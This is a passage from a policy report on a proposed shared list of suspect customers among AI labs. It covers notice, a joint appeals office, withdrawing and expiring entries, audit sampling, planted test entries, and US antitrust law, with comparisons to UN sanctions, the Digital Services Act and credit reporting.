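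Since 2024, petitioners have received the Ombudsperson's report itself, with only security-sensitive passages blacked out, whether they win or lose. They receive it after the decision, so it can help them understand the outcome or prepare another petition, but they can't use it to answer the evidence beforehand.

In one case, the UN had no money for the Ombudsperson's travel, so he cancelled his interviews with the petitioner and a character witness, and the committee had to allow two extra months. He worked on a consultant's contract, and its renewal depended on the budget. He announced his resignation in March 2025. If the labs appoint a reviewer, they should fund the position several years in advance so that no company can pressure the reviewer by delaying its share.

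Another weakness is that a government that proposed a name may sit on the committee that decides whether to remove it. Governments can also remove names without a petition. In February 2026 the committee delisted Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, after its former leader had become Syria's interim president and been delisted himself. According to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026), Denmark has warned that sanctions must not become a political instrument. A committee of AI labs would have the same problem when reviewing an entry against a member's competitor.

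### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU law behind the trusted flaggers, lets users challenge platforms' decisions. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms must normally send the user a statement of reasons. The statement gives the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automation and the ways to complain. Where relevant, it must also disclose that the platform acted on someone else's notice, but it identifies who sent the notice only if strictly necessary. Labs could copy this rule, so that a customer would learn that another lab's entry had contributed to the decision, but not always which lab it was.

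The user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. The user can also go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified. These bodies normally have 90 days to decide. Their decisions do not bind the platform, so a user can win and still have no account, which is a serious gap.

The European Commission reported that the outside bodies overturned platforms' decisions in about half of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Some of these reversals happened because platforms didn't cooperate. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the larger bodies, rules for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it the disputed content. Default rulings are a good way to make companies produce their evidence, but statistics should list them separately because nobody has examined whether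 the original decision was right.

### What AI labs publish about bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). It had banned far fewer accounts in earlier periods, with 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to a later update (Anthropic, 2025).

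| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

Other large labs do not appear to publish comparable figures for their AI services.

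The rise from 3% to 11% could mean that Anthropic's bans became less accurate, that its reviewers became more generous, or that it banned different kinds of users. The 2025 page describes bans for breaking the Usage Policy. The 2026 page also mentions the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, so some of the bans were for where a customer was, not what they did. Bulk account creation and spam can also account for very large numbers of bans. Anthropic gives no breakdown by reason, and a mistake about a customer's location isn't evidence of how well its investigators recognise attackers.

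The 11% is also a share of appeals filed. Some appeals from the end of June were probably still undecided, and some decisions must concern bans from 2025. The share of decided appeals that succeeded could be higher or lower.

The main difficulty in estimating how many bans were wrong is that about 96% of banned users did not appeal. If Anthropic's reviewers reopened only accounts that it had wrongly closed, at least 42,000 bans (0.37%) were wrong. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. The published figures aren't enough to narrow that range.

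Two invented labs show how little the overturn rate alone reveals. Each closes 100,000 accounts, and each has reviewers who never make a mistake.

| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent users who lose their accounts | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Innocent users who appeal | 500 (50%) | 400 (2%) |
| Malicious users who appeal | 3,960 (4%) | 3,200 (4%) |
| Overturn rate | 11% | 11% |

The careless lab wrongs 20 times as many people but has the same overturn rate, because hardly any of them appeal. Perhaps its emails give no reason, or people assume that nobody will read their complaint. A lab can lower its overturn rate by making the appeal form hard to find, because innocent users miss it while persistent fraudsters still find it.

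Reviewers make mistakes. They may believe a fraudster's story and lift a justified ban, or uphold a mistaken ban because they read the same incomplete file that led to it.

The appeal systems also differ in too many ways for anyone to rank them by their results:

| System | Who decides | What the person learns | Time | Share that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US watch list | The agencies that keep and use the list | Usually nothing; status and possibly reasons for some people on the No Fly List | No overall deadline | 36% of listed applicants removed or downgraded |
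| UN list | A committee of governments, on the Ombudsperson's advice | Most of the Ombudsperson's report, after the decision | 12 to 14 months in recent cases | 69% of decided cases |
| Outside bodies under the Digital Services Act | A certified body, without binding force | The platform's statement of reasons | Normally 90 days | About half of closed cases |
| Anthropic's bans | Anthropic | Not published | Not published | 11% of appeals filed |

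The 69% comes from a small number of people facing frozen assets, most of whom had a lawyer, while Anthropic's 11% includes anyone who submitted a form, so the two rates are hard to compare. In the table, the systems whose results look best for appellants have someone outside the listing organisation examine the case. Outsiders may be more willing to find a mistake, but people with strong cases may also be more willing to go through a longer procedure.

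### Does notice help attackers?

Investigators have a good reason not to tell people they are listed. US officials argue that disclosure could expose their sources and methods and let suspects change their behaviour, avoid detection and destroy evidence. AI labs face the same risk, and their adversaries can test a detection system much more easily than a terrorist can test airport security. A group with thousands of fraudulent accounts could use each one slightly differently, compare the notices it received and work out which behaviour triggered a ban.

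This objection is weaker once the lab has closed the account, because the attacker then knows that somebody noticed. Telling them "we closed your account for attacking a network" adds very little. Telling them that four other labs have their payment card details would help them more, since they would buy another card before those labs had finished investigating. Telling them which signal gave them away would help them most.

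One answer is to delay the notice by a few weeks, which gives the other labs time to look at matching accounts and save evidence. A delay that short doesn't protect a detection method, which may be useful for years. Delays also tend to become permanent unless someone sets an end date. Rahinah Ibrahim's lawyers discovered the mistake on the FBI form almost nine years after the agent made it, and the Finsbury Park Mosque learned about its World-Check entry from a journalist.

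A properly written summary of reasons protects methods better. It should give the act, the dates and the identifier that links the customer to the act, and leave out detection rules, thresholds and other people's identities. "You broke our rules on cybercrime" doesn't tell an innocent customer what to check. "Between 4 and 9 May, requests using your access key ran commands on other organisations' networks" lets the customer check its own records for those days, and reveals what the lab believes happened but not how the lab found out.

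Attackers could still learn something from thousands of such summaries. The Digital Services Act doesn't require a statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content, and labs could make a similar exception for large pools of accounts. Each account holder would at first receive only a general category, such as "fraudulent registration". Anyone who proved their identity and answered a few questions about the account would get the full summary. The questions are needed because criminals get other people to complete identity checks. This process would burden an innocent customer caught in a pool, but the burden is small compared with losing every account.

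Some evidence will be too sensitive even to summarize for the customer. A reviewer trusted by the contributor can then see the evidence and test it on the customer's behalf. By March 2025, the UN Ombudsperson had 22 standing agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified information, and one more for a single case. This access gives petitioners some protection against evidence they can't read.

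But permission to see evidence doesn't help if nobody sends it. In two UN cases that ended in mid-2024, seven governments did not reply to the Ombudsperson. Some of the governments that had proposed a name gave only their opinion on whether it should stay on the list. A cleared reviewer also can't know what the customer would say about a document the customer hasn't seen, so the reviewer has to ask questions that don't reveal the source, such as "Who had access to this key in May?" or "Do any of your staff connect through a proxy?" The Ombudsperson considers in-person interviews critical for judging a petitioner's credibility, but for a stolen key, a phone call and the customer's server logs should usually be enough.

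None of these answers is enough alone. Delay protects an active investigation, the summary gives the customer something to respond to, and the reviewer can test what the summary leaves out. With all three, an attacker learns little beyond the fact that the labs have noticed, which a closed account would reveal anyway. Some attackers will still hear about a shared entry earlier than they otherwise would have. That is worth accepting because notice may be the only way for an innocent customer to discover the entry and for the labs to discover their mistake.

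### One appeal for all the labs

The labs should set up one appeals office, under the panel that admits contributors, and link to it in every notice, so that a customer whom several labs suspect does not have to work out who first reported them. The customer files one appeal, and the office finds the entry, its copies and the labs that have acted on it.

The office should hear appeals only about shared entries and the actions labs took because of them. It could not handle appeals of every ban. Anthropic alone received 398,000 in six months, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 66,000 hours. Shared entries should be much rarer than bans, because a ban never creates one automatically. If the labs listed 20,000 customers a year and one in 20 appealed, the office would need about four full-time reviewers to spend six hours on each of the 1,000 appeals.

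The rules could be as follows. The time limits are judgment calls.

1. **Notice.** A lab that restricts, suspends or closes an account partly because of an entry tells the customer the same day. If no lab has done so, the contributor tells the customer within seven days of listing them. It uses contact details from before the suspicious activity, because a thief may have changed them.
2. **Delay.** The contributor can postpone its own notice for 30 days if it explains in writing which investigation the notice would harm. The office can extend this twice, to 90 days in all. If a police investigation needs longer, a cleared reviewer examines the entry every 90 days in the customer's absence.
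3. **Evidence.** Within five working days of an appeal, the contributor gives the reviewer the logs and the record of its original checks. If it misses the deadline, the customer wins by default.
4. **Reviewer.** The reviewer works for neither the contributor nor a lab that acted on the entry, and had no part in approving it. The customer receives the summary of reasons and can reply before the decision.
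5. **Decision.** The reviewer decides within 14 days of the appeal, or 28 if the case is complicated. The decision binds every lab on the list, includes written reasons and covers both whether the entry was true at first and whether it is still justified.

A default ruling removes the entry from the list, but a recipient with its own evidence of misuse should be able to keep the account closed. The contributor should also be able to resubmit the case with the evidence for a new review.

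People who have not received a notice may also ask whether they are on the list. Attackers will do this to find out whether the labs have detected them. The office can check every request and correct any error it finds, but during a permitted delay it should give everyone the same neutral reply. That reply resembles the old No Fly letters, except that the secrecy has an end date.

### Relief while the appeal runs

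An innocent software firm could go out of business if it lost its account for 14 days. But automatically reopening every account whose owner appeals would help attackers. If that rule had applied to all of Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026, it could have reopened up to 356,000 accounts whose owners had not won their appeals by the end of June.

The labs can handle the entry and the account separately. As soon as the office accepts an appeal, it marks the entry as disputed, and recipients may no longer use it to justify a new restriction. A restriction based only on the entry ends immediately, except in the emergencies described earlier. A suspension or ban based on a lab's own evidence stays in place, but the lab considers whether a narrower restriction would work. It might let the customer use a new access key with a low spending limit, or turn off only the function the attacker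 used. At the least, the customer should be able to download its data.

An attacker could appeal just to gain time, but this wouldn't help them much, because labs could keep watching the account and act on anything they saw. The office can also reject a second appeal that contains nothing new, as the UN Ombudsperson did with a repeat petition in the period to March 2025.

### The software firm's appeal

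In the stolen-key example, Lab A banned the software firm and listed its email domain and billing identifier. Suppose Lab B then suspended the firm's account because of those entries, although Lab B had seen only ordinary use. If neither lab told the firm about the listing, the firm would know only that two suppliers had dropped it in the same week. If it wrote to Lab B, the staff there would find an entry from another lab and no evidence they could discuss.

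Under the procedure above, Lab B notifies the firm the same day, saying that another lab's entry contributed to the suspension. Lab A's notice gives the dates of the break-ins and the last four characters of the access key. The firm looks up those dates and finds that its servers sent far fewer requests than Lab A billed. It files one appeal that evening, with its logs.

The next morning the office marks both entries as disputed, and Lab B has to reopen the account because it has no evidence of its own. Lab A sends its records on the fourth day. The reviewer compares the two sets of logs and finds that every malicious request came through a proxy the firm had never used, while the firm's ordinary requests continued from its usual address. On the seventh day the reviewer rules that both entries were false from the start, and the office tells every recipient. Lab A reopens the firm's account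 with a new key.

The student at Lab C needs a different remedy, because the proxy entry that matched the student was correct. If Lab C restricted the student's account, the reviewer would leave the entry alone and tell Lab C that it had the wrong person. Lab C should then record on the student's account that it has already checked this match, so that the proxy doesn't trigger the restriction again. TSA does this for travellers it has confused with someone on the watch list. It adds them to a "Cleared List" and gives them a number to enter when they book. Lab C doesn't need a number, because it already knows which account is the student's.

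## Withdrawing, expiring and auditing entries

Deleting an entry that an appeal has shown to be false is easy, but it may achieve little if another lab has already copied the entry. Suppose that Lab B, after suspending the software firm in the stolen-key example, had also listed the firm in a new entry, as if Lab B had found the misuse itself. That entry would stay on the list after Lab A deleted its own two false entries. Other labs would continue to match the firm, and Lab A might even ban its own customer again because of Lab B's entry.

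Security teams exchange YARA rules, which are search patterns for recognising malicious files, through public code collections. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) counted more than 8.4 million occurrences of these rules in 1,853 collections, and the vast majority were duplicates. People had copied the rules instead of linking to them, so an author's correction to a rule doesn't reach the other copies.

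Deleting an entry also leaves past decisions in place. If a lab closed an account in March because of an entry that is deleted in May, the lab's software stops finding a match, and nobody has a reason to review the account.

### How to withdraw an entry

The STIX format for threat information includes a message for withdrawing an indicator. In an example from the documentation of stix2, a STIX software library, the withdrawn indicator keeps its permanent identifier and creation date but gets a new modification date and a field that marks it as revoked. A recipient can use the identifier to find its own copy.

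Under the STIX specification's *Versioning* rules, only the organisation that created an object may revoke it, and revocation is permanent. The rules don't specify what recipients should do with revoked data. Anyone else who changes an object must give the new version its own identifier, as a participant noted in OASIS's *clarification on object creator text*, a mailing-list discussion. This prevents outsiders from tampering with an entry, but revoking the original has no effect on a changed copy.

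The origin numbers proposed earlier would solve this problem, because every copy of a finding keeps the same one. The labs would also need a way to withdraw entries whose contributor has left the scheme, so the appeals office should have the power to withdraw any entry. A withdrawal could then work like this, with time limits that are judgment calls:

1. Every entry has a permanent identifier. Recipients record it, along with the origin number, next to each match and each decision that the entry influenced.
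2. The contributor or the appeals office sends a message with both numbers and the reason. The entry may have been false from the start, it may have gone out of date, or the contributor may no longer have the evidence.
3. Within 24 hours, each recipient confirms that it has stopped using the entry and all copies with the same origin number. It also forwards the message to anyone to whom it passed the entry. The list's operator contacts recipients that don't confirm.
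4. Within three working days, each recipient looks up the decisions it had linked to the entry. If the entry was false, the recipient lifts any restriction based on it alone. If it also had evidence of its own, a reviewer decides the case again without the entry.
5. The recipient reports how many decisions it reopened and how many accounts it restored.

Without the confirmations, nobody would know which recipients still had a withdrawn entry active. If each of five recipients carries out 95% of withdrawals correctly, and their failures are independent, all five will succeed only 77% of the time, so nearly a quarter of withdrawn entries would remain active somewhere.

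Recipients need to know why an entry was withdrawn because the reason determines which past decisions they must reopen. If a network address has passed to a new user, the entry was once correct, and an old ban may still be right. But if the entry was false from the start, every decision that relied on it is in doubt.

An entry with a different origin number stays on the list, but its contributor should check it again, because independent findings can share the same mistake.

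### The duty to correct credit reports

US credit reporting has the most developed rules for correcting shared information about people. Banks and other companies, which the law calls furnishers, send information about their customers to three national agencies, and the agencies sell reports to lenders. A person who thinks an item is wrong can dispute it with the agency. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out what happens next:

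- The agency must investigate free of charge within 30 days, or 45 if the person sends relevant information during that time. It must tell the furnisher about the dispute within five business days.
- If the item is inaccurate or incomplete, or if the agency can't verify it, the agency must delete or correct it and tell the furnisher.
- The agency may restore a deleted item only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate. It must then tell the person within five business days.
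- The agency must have reasonable procedures to keep deleted items from reappearing.
- The national agencies must run an automated system through which a furnisher that confirms an error can report it to all of them.

The labs should adopt the rule on unverifiable items, because otherwise a contributor could keep an entry on the list by losing the evidence. They also need the rules on reappearance, because a furnisher that corrects the agency's file but not its own will send the same error again with its next update, and a lab with an automatic feed could do the same. The shared list should therefore keep a minimal record of withdrawn entries and reject new entries for the same identifiers unless the contributor certifies that it has new evidence. Only the software that checks new entries should be able to read this record, so that the record doesn't become another list of suspects.

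The law is weaker on past recipients. The agency has to tell a lender about a deletion only if the person asks and names the lender, and the lender received the report in the previous six months (two years for employers). The procedure does not oblige a lender to reconsider a loan it refused because of the error. AI labs can do better with little effort, because the shared list's operator knows who received each entry.

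### How many credit reports were wrong

Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to measure the accuracy of credit reports. For its 2012 study, 1,001 people reviewed 2,968 of their own reports from the three major credit bureaus with a researcher's help, and disputed possible errors through the normal procedure. Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO credit score, rescored the reports that had possible errors, and the researchers compared the reports before and after the disputes.

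About 26% of participants in an FTC study of consumer credit reports found at least one error that might affect their credit score, according to the law firm Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*. The FTC reports that 20% disputed errors and had at least one report changed, and that 13% saw their score change. For 5%, the errors could have led to worse terms on loans or insurance.

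A slide shown to the Utah Legislature cited the same study as showing that 97.8% of credit reports are materially accurate. That is consistent with the 5% figure, which is a share of people rather than reports. The other 2.2% of reports had an error that could raise the price of credit. Each person has three reports, and one bad report can be enough to spoil a loan application. A customer of an AI lab may likewise have several identifiers on the shared list, so the labs should publish error rates per customer as well as per entry.

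The study's count of corrections is an inexact measure of errors. The agencies must also delete items they can't verify, some of which may have been true, and they may have left real errors in place. In a follow-up, the FTC found that most people with an unresolved dispute still believed that at least one of the disputed items was wrong, though they could be mistaken.

Few people use the dispute procedure on their own. Between 1.3% and 3.9% of consumers file a dispute, according to a 2012 paper by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cited in PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, an industry press release. In the FTC study, where participants had help reading their reports, about 20% obtained a correction. The percentages may cover different periods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most errors never lead to a complaint, even though anyone can ask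 to see their file. The labs therefore can't rely on appeals alone to remove errors from their list.

### Letting entries expire

An expiry date removes an entry even if nobody complains about it. MISP, an open-source platform on which organisations share threat indicators, can calculate how much weight an indicator should still have. MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019) explains the idea, and Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms*, give the formula:

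score = base score × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

- The base score is the starting value, from 0 to 100. MISP computes it from labels that describe, for example, how reliable the source is.
- t is the time since somebody last saw the indicator in use.
- τ (tau) is the indicator's lifetime, after which its score is zero.
- δ (delta) is the decay speed. If it is 1, the score falls in a straight line. If it is higher, most of the fall comes early, and if it is lower, most of it comes late.

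Mokaddem and colleagues use a hacked web server as their example for a network address. The internet provider gives the server's owner a week to clean it up, so τ is 7 days. Blocklists need about two days to spread the warning, after which the attacker will probably have moved on, so the score should halve in that time. For a base score of 80 to fall to 40 in two days, δ has to be about 1.81, since 80 × (1 − (2/7)^(1/1.81)) ≈ 40. The paper prints 0.55 for δ, but that is the value of 1/δ. Using 0.55 as δ gives a score of about 72 after two days.

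A payment identifier usually keeps the same owner for longer. Some MISP members share the bank accounts of money mules, people who pass on stolen money, so that their accounting systems can warn staff who are about to pay into one. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, uses a lifetime of 60 days and a δ of 0.3 for a malicious file. These would also be plausible starting values for a payment identifier. With them, a base score of 80 falls to 80 × (1 − (48/60)^(1/0.3)), or 42, after 48 days.

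| Days since the last sighting | Score of the network address | Score of the payment identifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 80 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 |
| 4 | 21 | 80 |
| 7 | 0 | 80 |
| 30 | 0 | 72 |
| 48 | 0 | 42 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |

Each organisation sets a threshold score below which it treats an indicator as expired. At a threshold of 30, the address would expire after three days and the payment identifier after 52. The score only ranks indicators by how current and well sourced they are, and doesn't estimate the chance that a customer is malicious.

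Choosing the lifetime is difficult. Mokaddem and colleagues studied 583,783 web addresses from phishing campaigns, which use fake pages to steal passwords, and chose a lifetime of five days. In a two-month simulation, nearly 60% of the removals were correct and 40% came too early. The researchers seem to have mixed up δ and 1/δ here too, which may have made the scores fall too fast.

An entry's useful lifetime also depends on the attacker. *Adversary-Aware IOC Retention* compared three state-linked hacking groups and found that APT29 abandoned its domains sooner than the other two. After 18 days, the standard formula gave one APT29 domain a score of 64, while a version adjusted to the group's habits gave it 3.25. The study left out network addresses because they changed too quickly. *Optimizing IOC Retention Time*, a guide from the security vendor Netresec, suggests keeping those for about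 two weeks after the last sighting.

MISP's handling of sightings would prolong false entries on a list of customers. Every new sighting resets an entry's score to its starting value, which makes sense for a malicious file because the file is as dangerous as before. But the software firm's billing identifier matches at Lab B whenever the firm uses Lab B's model. If each match counted as a sighting, the firm's normal use would keep renewing the false entry. An entry should be extended only when there is evidence of new misuse. MISP also lets users report false positives. As of October 2024, however, *MISP and Decaying of Indicators* (2024), by CIRCL, the Luxembourg team that develops the platform, still listed letting such reports lower the score as a future improvement.

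Expired entries aren't deleted from MISP, which suits analysts who study old attacks. But each organisation can choose its own expiry settings. If AI labs did the same, a single entry could leave a customer under suspicion at one lab after another had cleared them. AI labs should therefore put a fixed expiry date in each entry and require all recipients to observe it. They could use MISP's decay formula to decide which leads to investigate first.

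### The audits of Automated Indicator Sharing

Withdrawal and expiry reduce the number of false entries, but they don't show how many remain. Feedback from recipients doesn't show this either, as they have commented on only about 2% of the hashes in GIFCT's terrorism database. Someone has to check the individual entries, but the US government's experience shows that regular audits can go on for years without doing so.

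CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) since 2016. Companies and government bodies use it to exchange threat indicators within moments. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reviews it every two years, most recently in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
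|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Two participants account for most of the changes in the number of indicators shared. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that the total fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024, and by the end of the year it had supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the collection for federal agencies.

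The 2024 total also combines these two collections. The new participant put more than 4 million items into each, so the total probably includes many of them twice. Recipients would struggle to notice how much they depend on one source, because CISA removes contributors' names before passing the indicators on.

The reviews contain much less about quality. The review covering 2019 and 2020 found that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. CISA has since added an "opinion score" to every indicator so recipients can filter out those more likely to cause false alarms. The 2025 report doesn't test whether indicators with high scores are correct more often.

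For that report, the auditors examined 17 unclassified items from 2023 and 17 from 2024. They checked whether CISA had classified the items correctly and shared them adequately and on time, but not whether the indicators were malicious. They describe the sample as judgmental, meaning that they picked the items, in the report's account of its method, but as random in its answers to a questionnaire. The auditors also asked 135 participants for their views. Ten replied, all private organisations, and those interviewed found the programme useful.

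The main finding in 2025 was that CISA had no final plan for AIS after the law behind it expired that September. AIS cost about $1 million a month. CISA agreed to weigh the programme's costs and benefits and expected to finish by 30 June 2026. It could count participants and indicators in that review, but it had no measured error rate.

### How many entries to check

Auditors can estimate a list's error rate by checking a random sample of entries. If 1% of entries were false, a random sample of 300 would contain no false ones only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). So if auditors find no errors in 300 entries, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For error-free samples of other sizes, 3 divided by the sample size gives a rough upper limit. Even if the AIS auditors had drawn 17 items at random and confirmed that all of them were malicious, the error rate could still have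 been as high as 16% at the same confidence level.

When a small sample does contain errors, the range of plausible error rates is wide. Three errors in 50 entries suggest a rate of 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. A panel that suspended a contributor on that evidence could be punishing the contributor for bad luck. In the earlier example, 12 of a contributor's 50 decided entries were false. If those 50 had been a random sample, the range would be about 13% to 38%, so the panel could be fairly sure that the contributor had missed the 90% standard.

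The labs should draw a separate sample for each kind of identifier. On a list like Lantern's, where only 0.7% of the entries are account information, a random sample of 300 would include about two accounts. Even if the auditors found no errors in that sample, they would know almost nothing about the accuracy of the account entries, which are the most likely to harm a person.

For each sampled entry, two reviewers who don't work for the contributor should read its evidence and decide what it shows. If each review takes an hour, 300 entries would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work for one person. That seems manageable for a group of companies this size. If the evidence is missing, the reviewers should report the entry separately.

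The auditors should also contact some of the customers who have already received notice and ask for their side, because a contributor's logs can mislead everyone who reads them, as in the stolen-key example.

### Planted entries

Auditors can check contributors by sampling entries, but they also need to know what recipients do with those entries. They can find out by adding a harmless entry to the list and tracking how recipients use it. Kaspersky ran a similar test in 2010, but didn't ask its competitors first.

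Galloway and colleagues took more precautions with the imitation malware they sent to security companies. They put an opt-out link in every program and network request, displayed a message for any human analyst who ran the program, and limited the malware to five generations of copies. Even so, the 90 programs they submitted over three experiments ran 1,827 times on other organisations' machines. The researchers told the companies only afterwards. Two asked to opt out but agreed to stay in the study anonymously.

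In the tests, services that look up web addresses blocked some of the researchers' domains between one hour and two days after the upload, well before the registrar suspended any. The number of security products that flagged an address was not significantly related to whether anyone blocked it. Galloway and colleagues suggest that organisations could also plant such indicators to detect breaches of their sharing agreements. If each recipient gets a different indicator, one that turns up elsewhere shows whose copy leaked.

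Every AI lab has to sign up to the scheme anyway, so each could agree in writing at that point that tests will take place, without knowing when. The auditors would open two ordinary paid accounts at each lab, use both for harmless work and add the billing identifier of one to the shared list. If a lab closes both accounts, the entry is unlikely to be the reason.

| What happens to the listed test account | What it suggests |
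|---|---|
| A lab closes it within seconds | Software acts on matches without a review |
| A lab closes it after an investigator has looked at it | The investigator relied on the entry, since there was no misuse to find |
| A lab lists it with a new origin number | The lab copied the entry and presented it as its own finding |
| It stays closed after the auditors withdraw the entry | The lab didn't reopen its decision |
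| Nothing | The lab dismissed the match, or it doesn't check the list |

The auditors need the lab's record of the match to distinguish between the two explanations in the last row. They should also plant several entries over a year, because one quick closure could be an accident.

Tests that use planted entries need limits. Auditors should list only identifiers they control, and each entry should expire after 14 days. One senior person at every lab should know about the test and be able to stop it, especially before anyone reports the account to the police. The labs should leave planted entries out of their error rates and tell the investigators afterwards. Some staff will resent the deception, and staff will spend time on false leads, but running only a few tests a year should limit both problems. The tests may also help by making investigators check real entries more carefully, since any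 of them could be a test.

### Figures to publish

Outsiders can judge the scheme only if the labs publish the results of this work. Lantern reports how many signals its members delete, but not how many of those were wrong. At least once a year, the labs should publish:

- the number of active entries, customers and separate origins, by kind of identifier, with the share that comes from the largest contributor
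- the number of matches, how many of them a person reviewed, and how many led to each response, from monitoring to a ban
- the size of each audit sample, the errors and missing evidence that the auditors found, and the range of error rates that fits the result
- withdrawals by reason, with the median and longest time until every recipient had confirmed
- decisions reopened and accounts restored after a withdrawal
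- appeals filed, decided and won, with default rulings counted separately
- the number of planted entries, and how many of them a lab copied or acted on without a review

Attackers would learn little from yearly totals, but a very small count could still reveal something useful to them, for instance if the labs had listed only two customers for biological weapons work that year. The labs could then publish a range, such as "fewer than ten", and give the exact number to the auditors.

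## Keeping the scheme within the law

A shared list creates legal risks for the labs because they are competitors telling each other that certain customers may be criminals. The most relevant laws are competition law, EU data protection law, the US law on sharing information about cyber threats, and defamation and contract law. Legislators and judges developed these laws with other industries in mind, so it is often uncertain how a court would apply them to AI labs.

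### When a shared list becomes a boycott

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", by examining their actual effect on competition. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the harm or the reasons in each case. A group boycott, in which companies agree not to deal with someone, can fall into either category.

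Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange. They relied on private telephone wires to larger firms, many of them members, for up-to-date prices. In February 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect the wires. It gave Silver no warning, and when he called, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, it told him its policy was not to disclose its reasons. According to his lawsuit, one of his firms soon stopped operating and the other shrank.

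In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the joint refusal to deal with Silver would be illegal per se in an ordinary industry. The Exchange's duty under a 1934 law to police its members could justify some refusals, but not this one, because the Exchange had not told Silver the charges or let him answer them. The Court did not consider whether the Exchange's reasons, most of which came out during the lawsuit, were good ones.

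The members had agreed to obey the Exchange when they joined, long before it considered Silver's case, but the Court still treated their refusal as collective. Labs that promise in advance to ban everyone on a shared list would be in much the same position, even if they never discussed a particular customer.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited the reach of *Silver* in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled one of them without an explanation or a hearing. The Court rejected the shop's argument that the lack of a hearing made the expulsion illegal per se. It held that whether a member gets a hearing doesn't affect whether its expulsion is an illegal boycott. *Silver* was different because the Exchange was relying on a special law to excuse conduct that would otherwise have been illegal.

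After *Northwest*, an expulsion of this kind is illegal per se only if the group has market power or controls something that companies need to compete. Otherwise, a court applies the rule of reason. The Court noted that the boycotts it had condemned outright generally targeted competitors and usually had no plausible benefit for the market.

The leading labs together may well have market power, and a software firm built on their models could struggle without them. But most listed users don't compete with the labs, and keeping criminals out is a plausible benefit, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason to an ordinary fraudster's entry. The legal risk is much greater when labs list a rival they accuse of copying their models, because the entry harms a competitor.

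*Northwest* also matters for the panel that would admit and suspend contributors. A lab that loses access to the list could complain that its competitors have shut it out of something it needs. Letting a suspended lab keep receiving entries, as proposed earlier, weakens that complaint.

### US antitrust guidance in 2026

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. On 23 February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new ones, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The Justice Department asked for comments on topics including data sharing and "conditional dealing with competitors". The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked experts what the guidelines should cover. In the meantime,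 the agencies judge collaborations case by case on general principles, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman.

The two agencies were more encouraging in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. That description fits a malicious file's hash better than it fits a customer's billing identifier.

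The labs have been uncertain about competition law from the start. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' lawyers and experts on the scope and legal protections of its agreement.

Most of the public dispute in 2026 was about whether labs may agree to slow down AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would not wait for one. Both statements now appear in a lawsuit that four consumers brought against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

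The companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair doubted their sincerity, and its *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described a similar reaction from the administration.

A narrower proposal would exempt labs that share threat information. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill to do this, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) also support legislation to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

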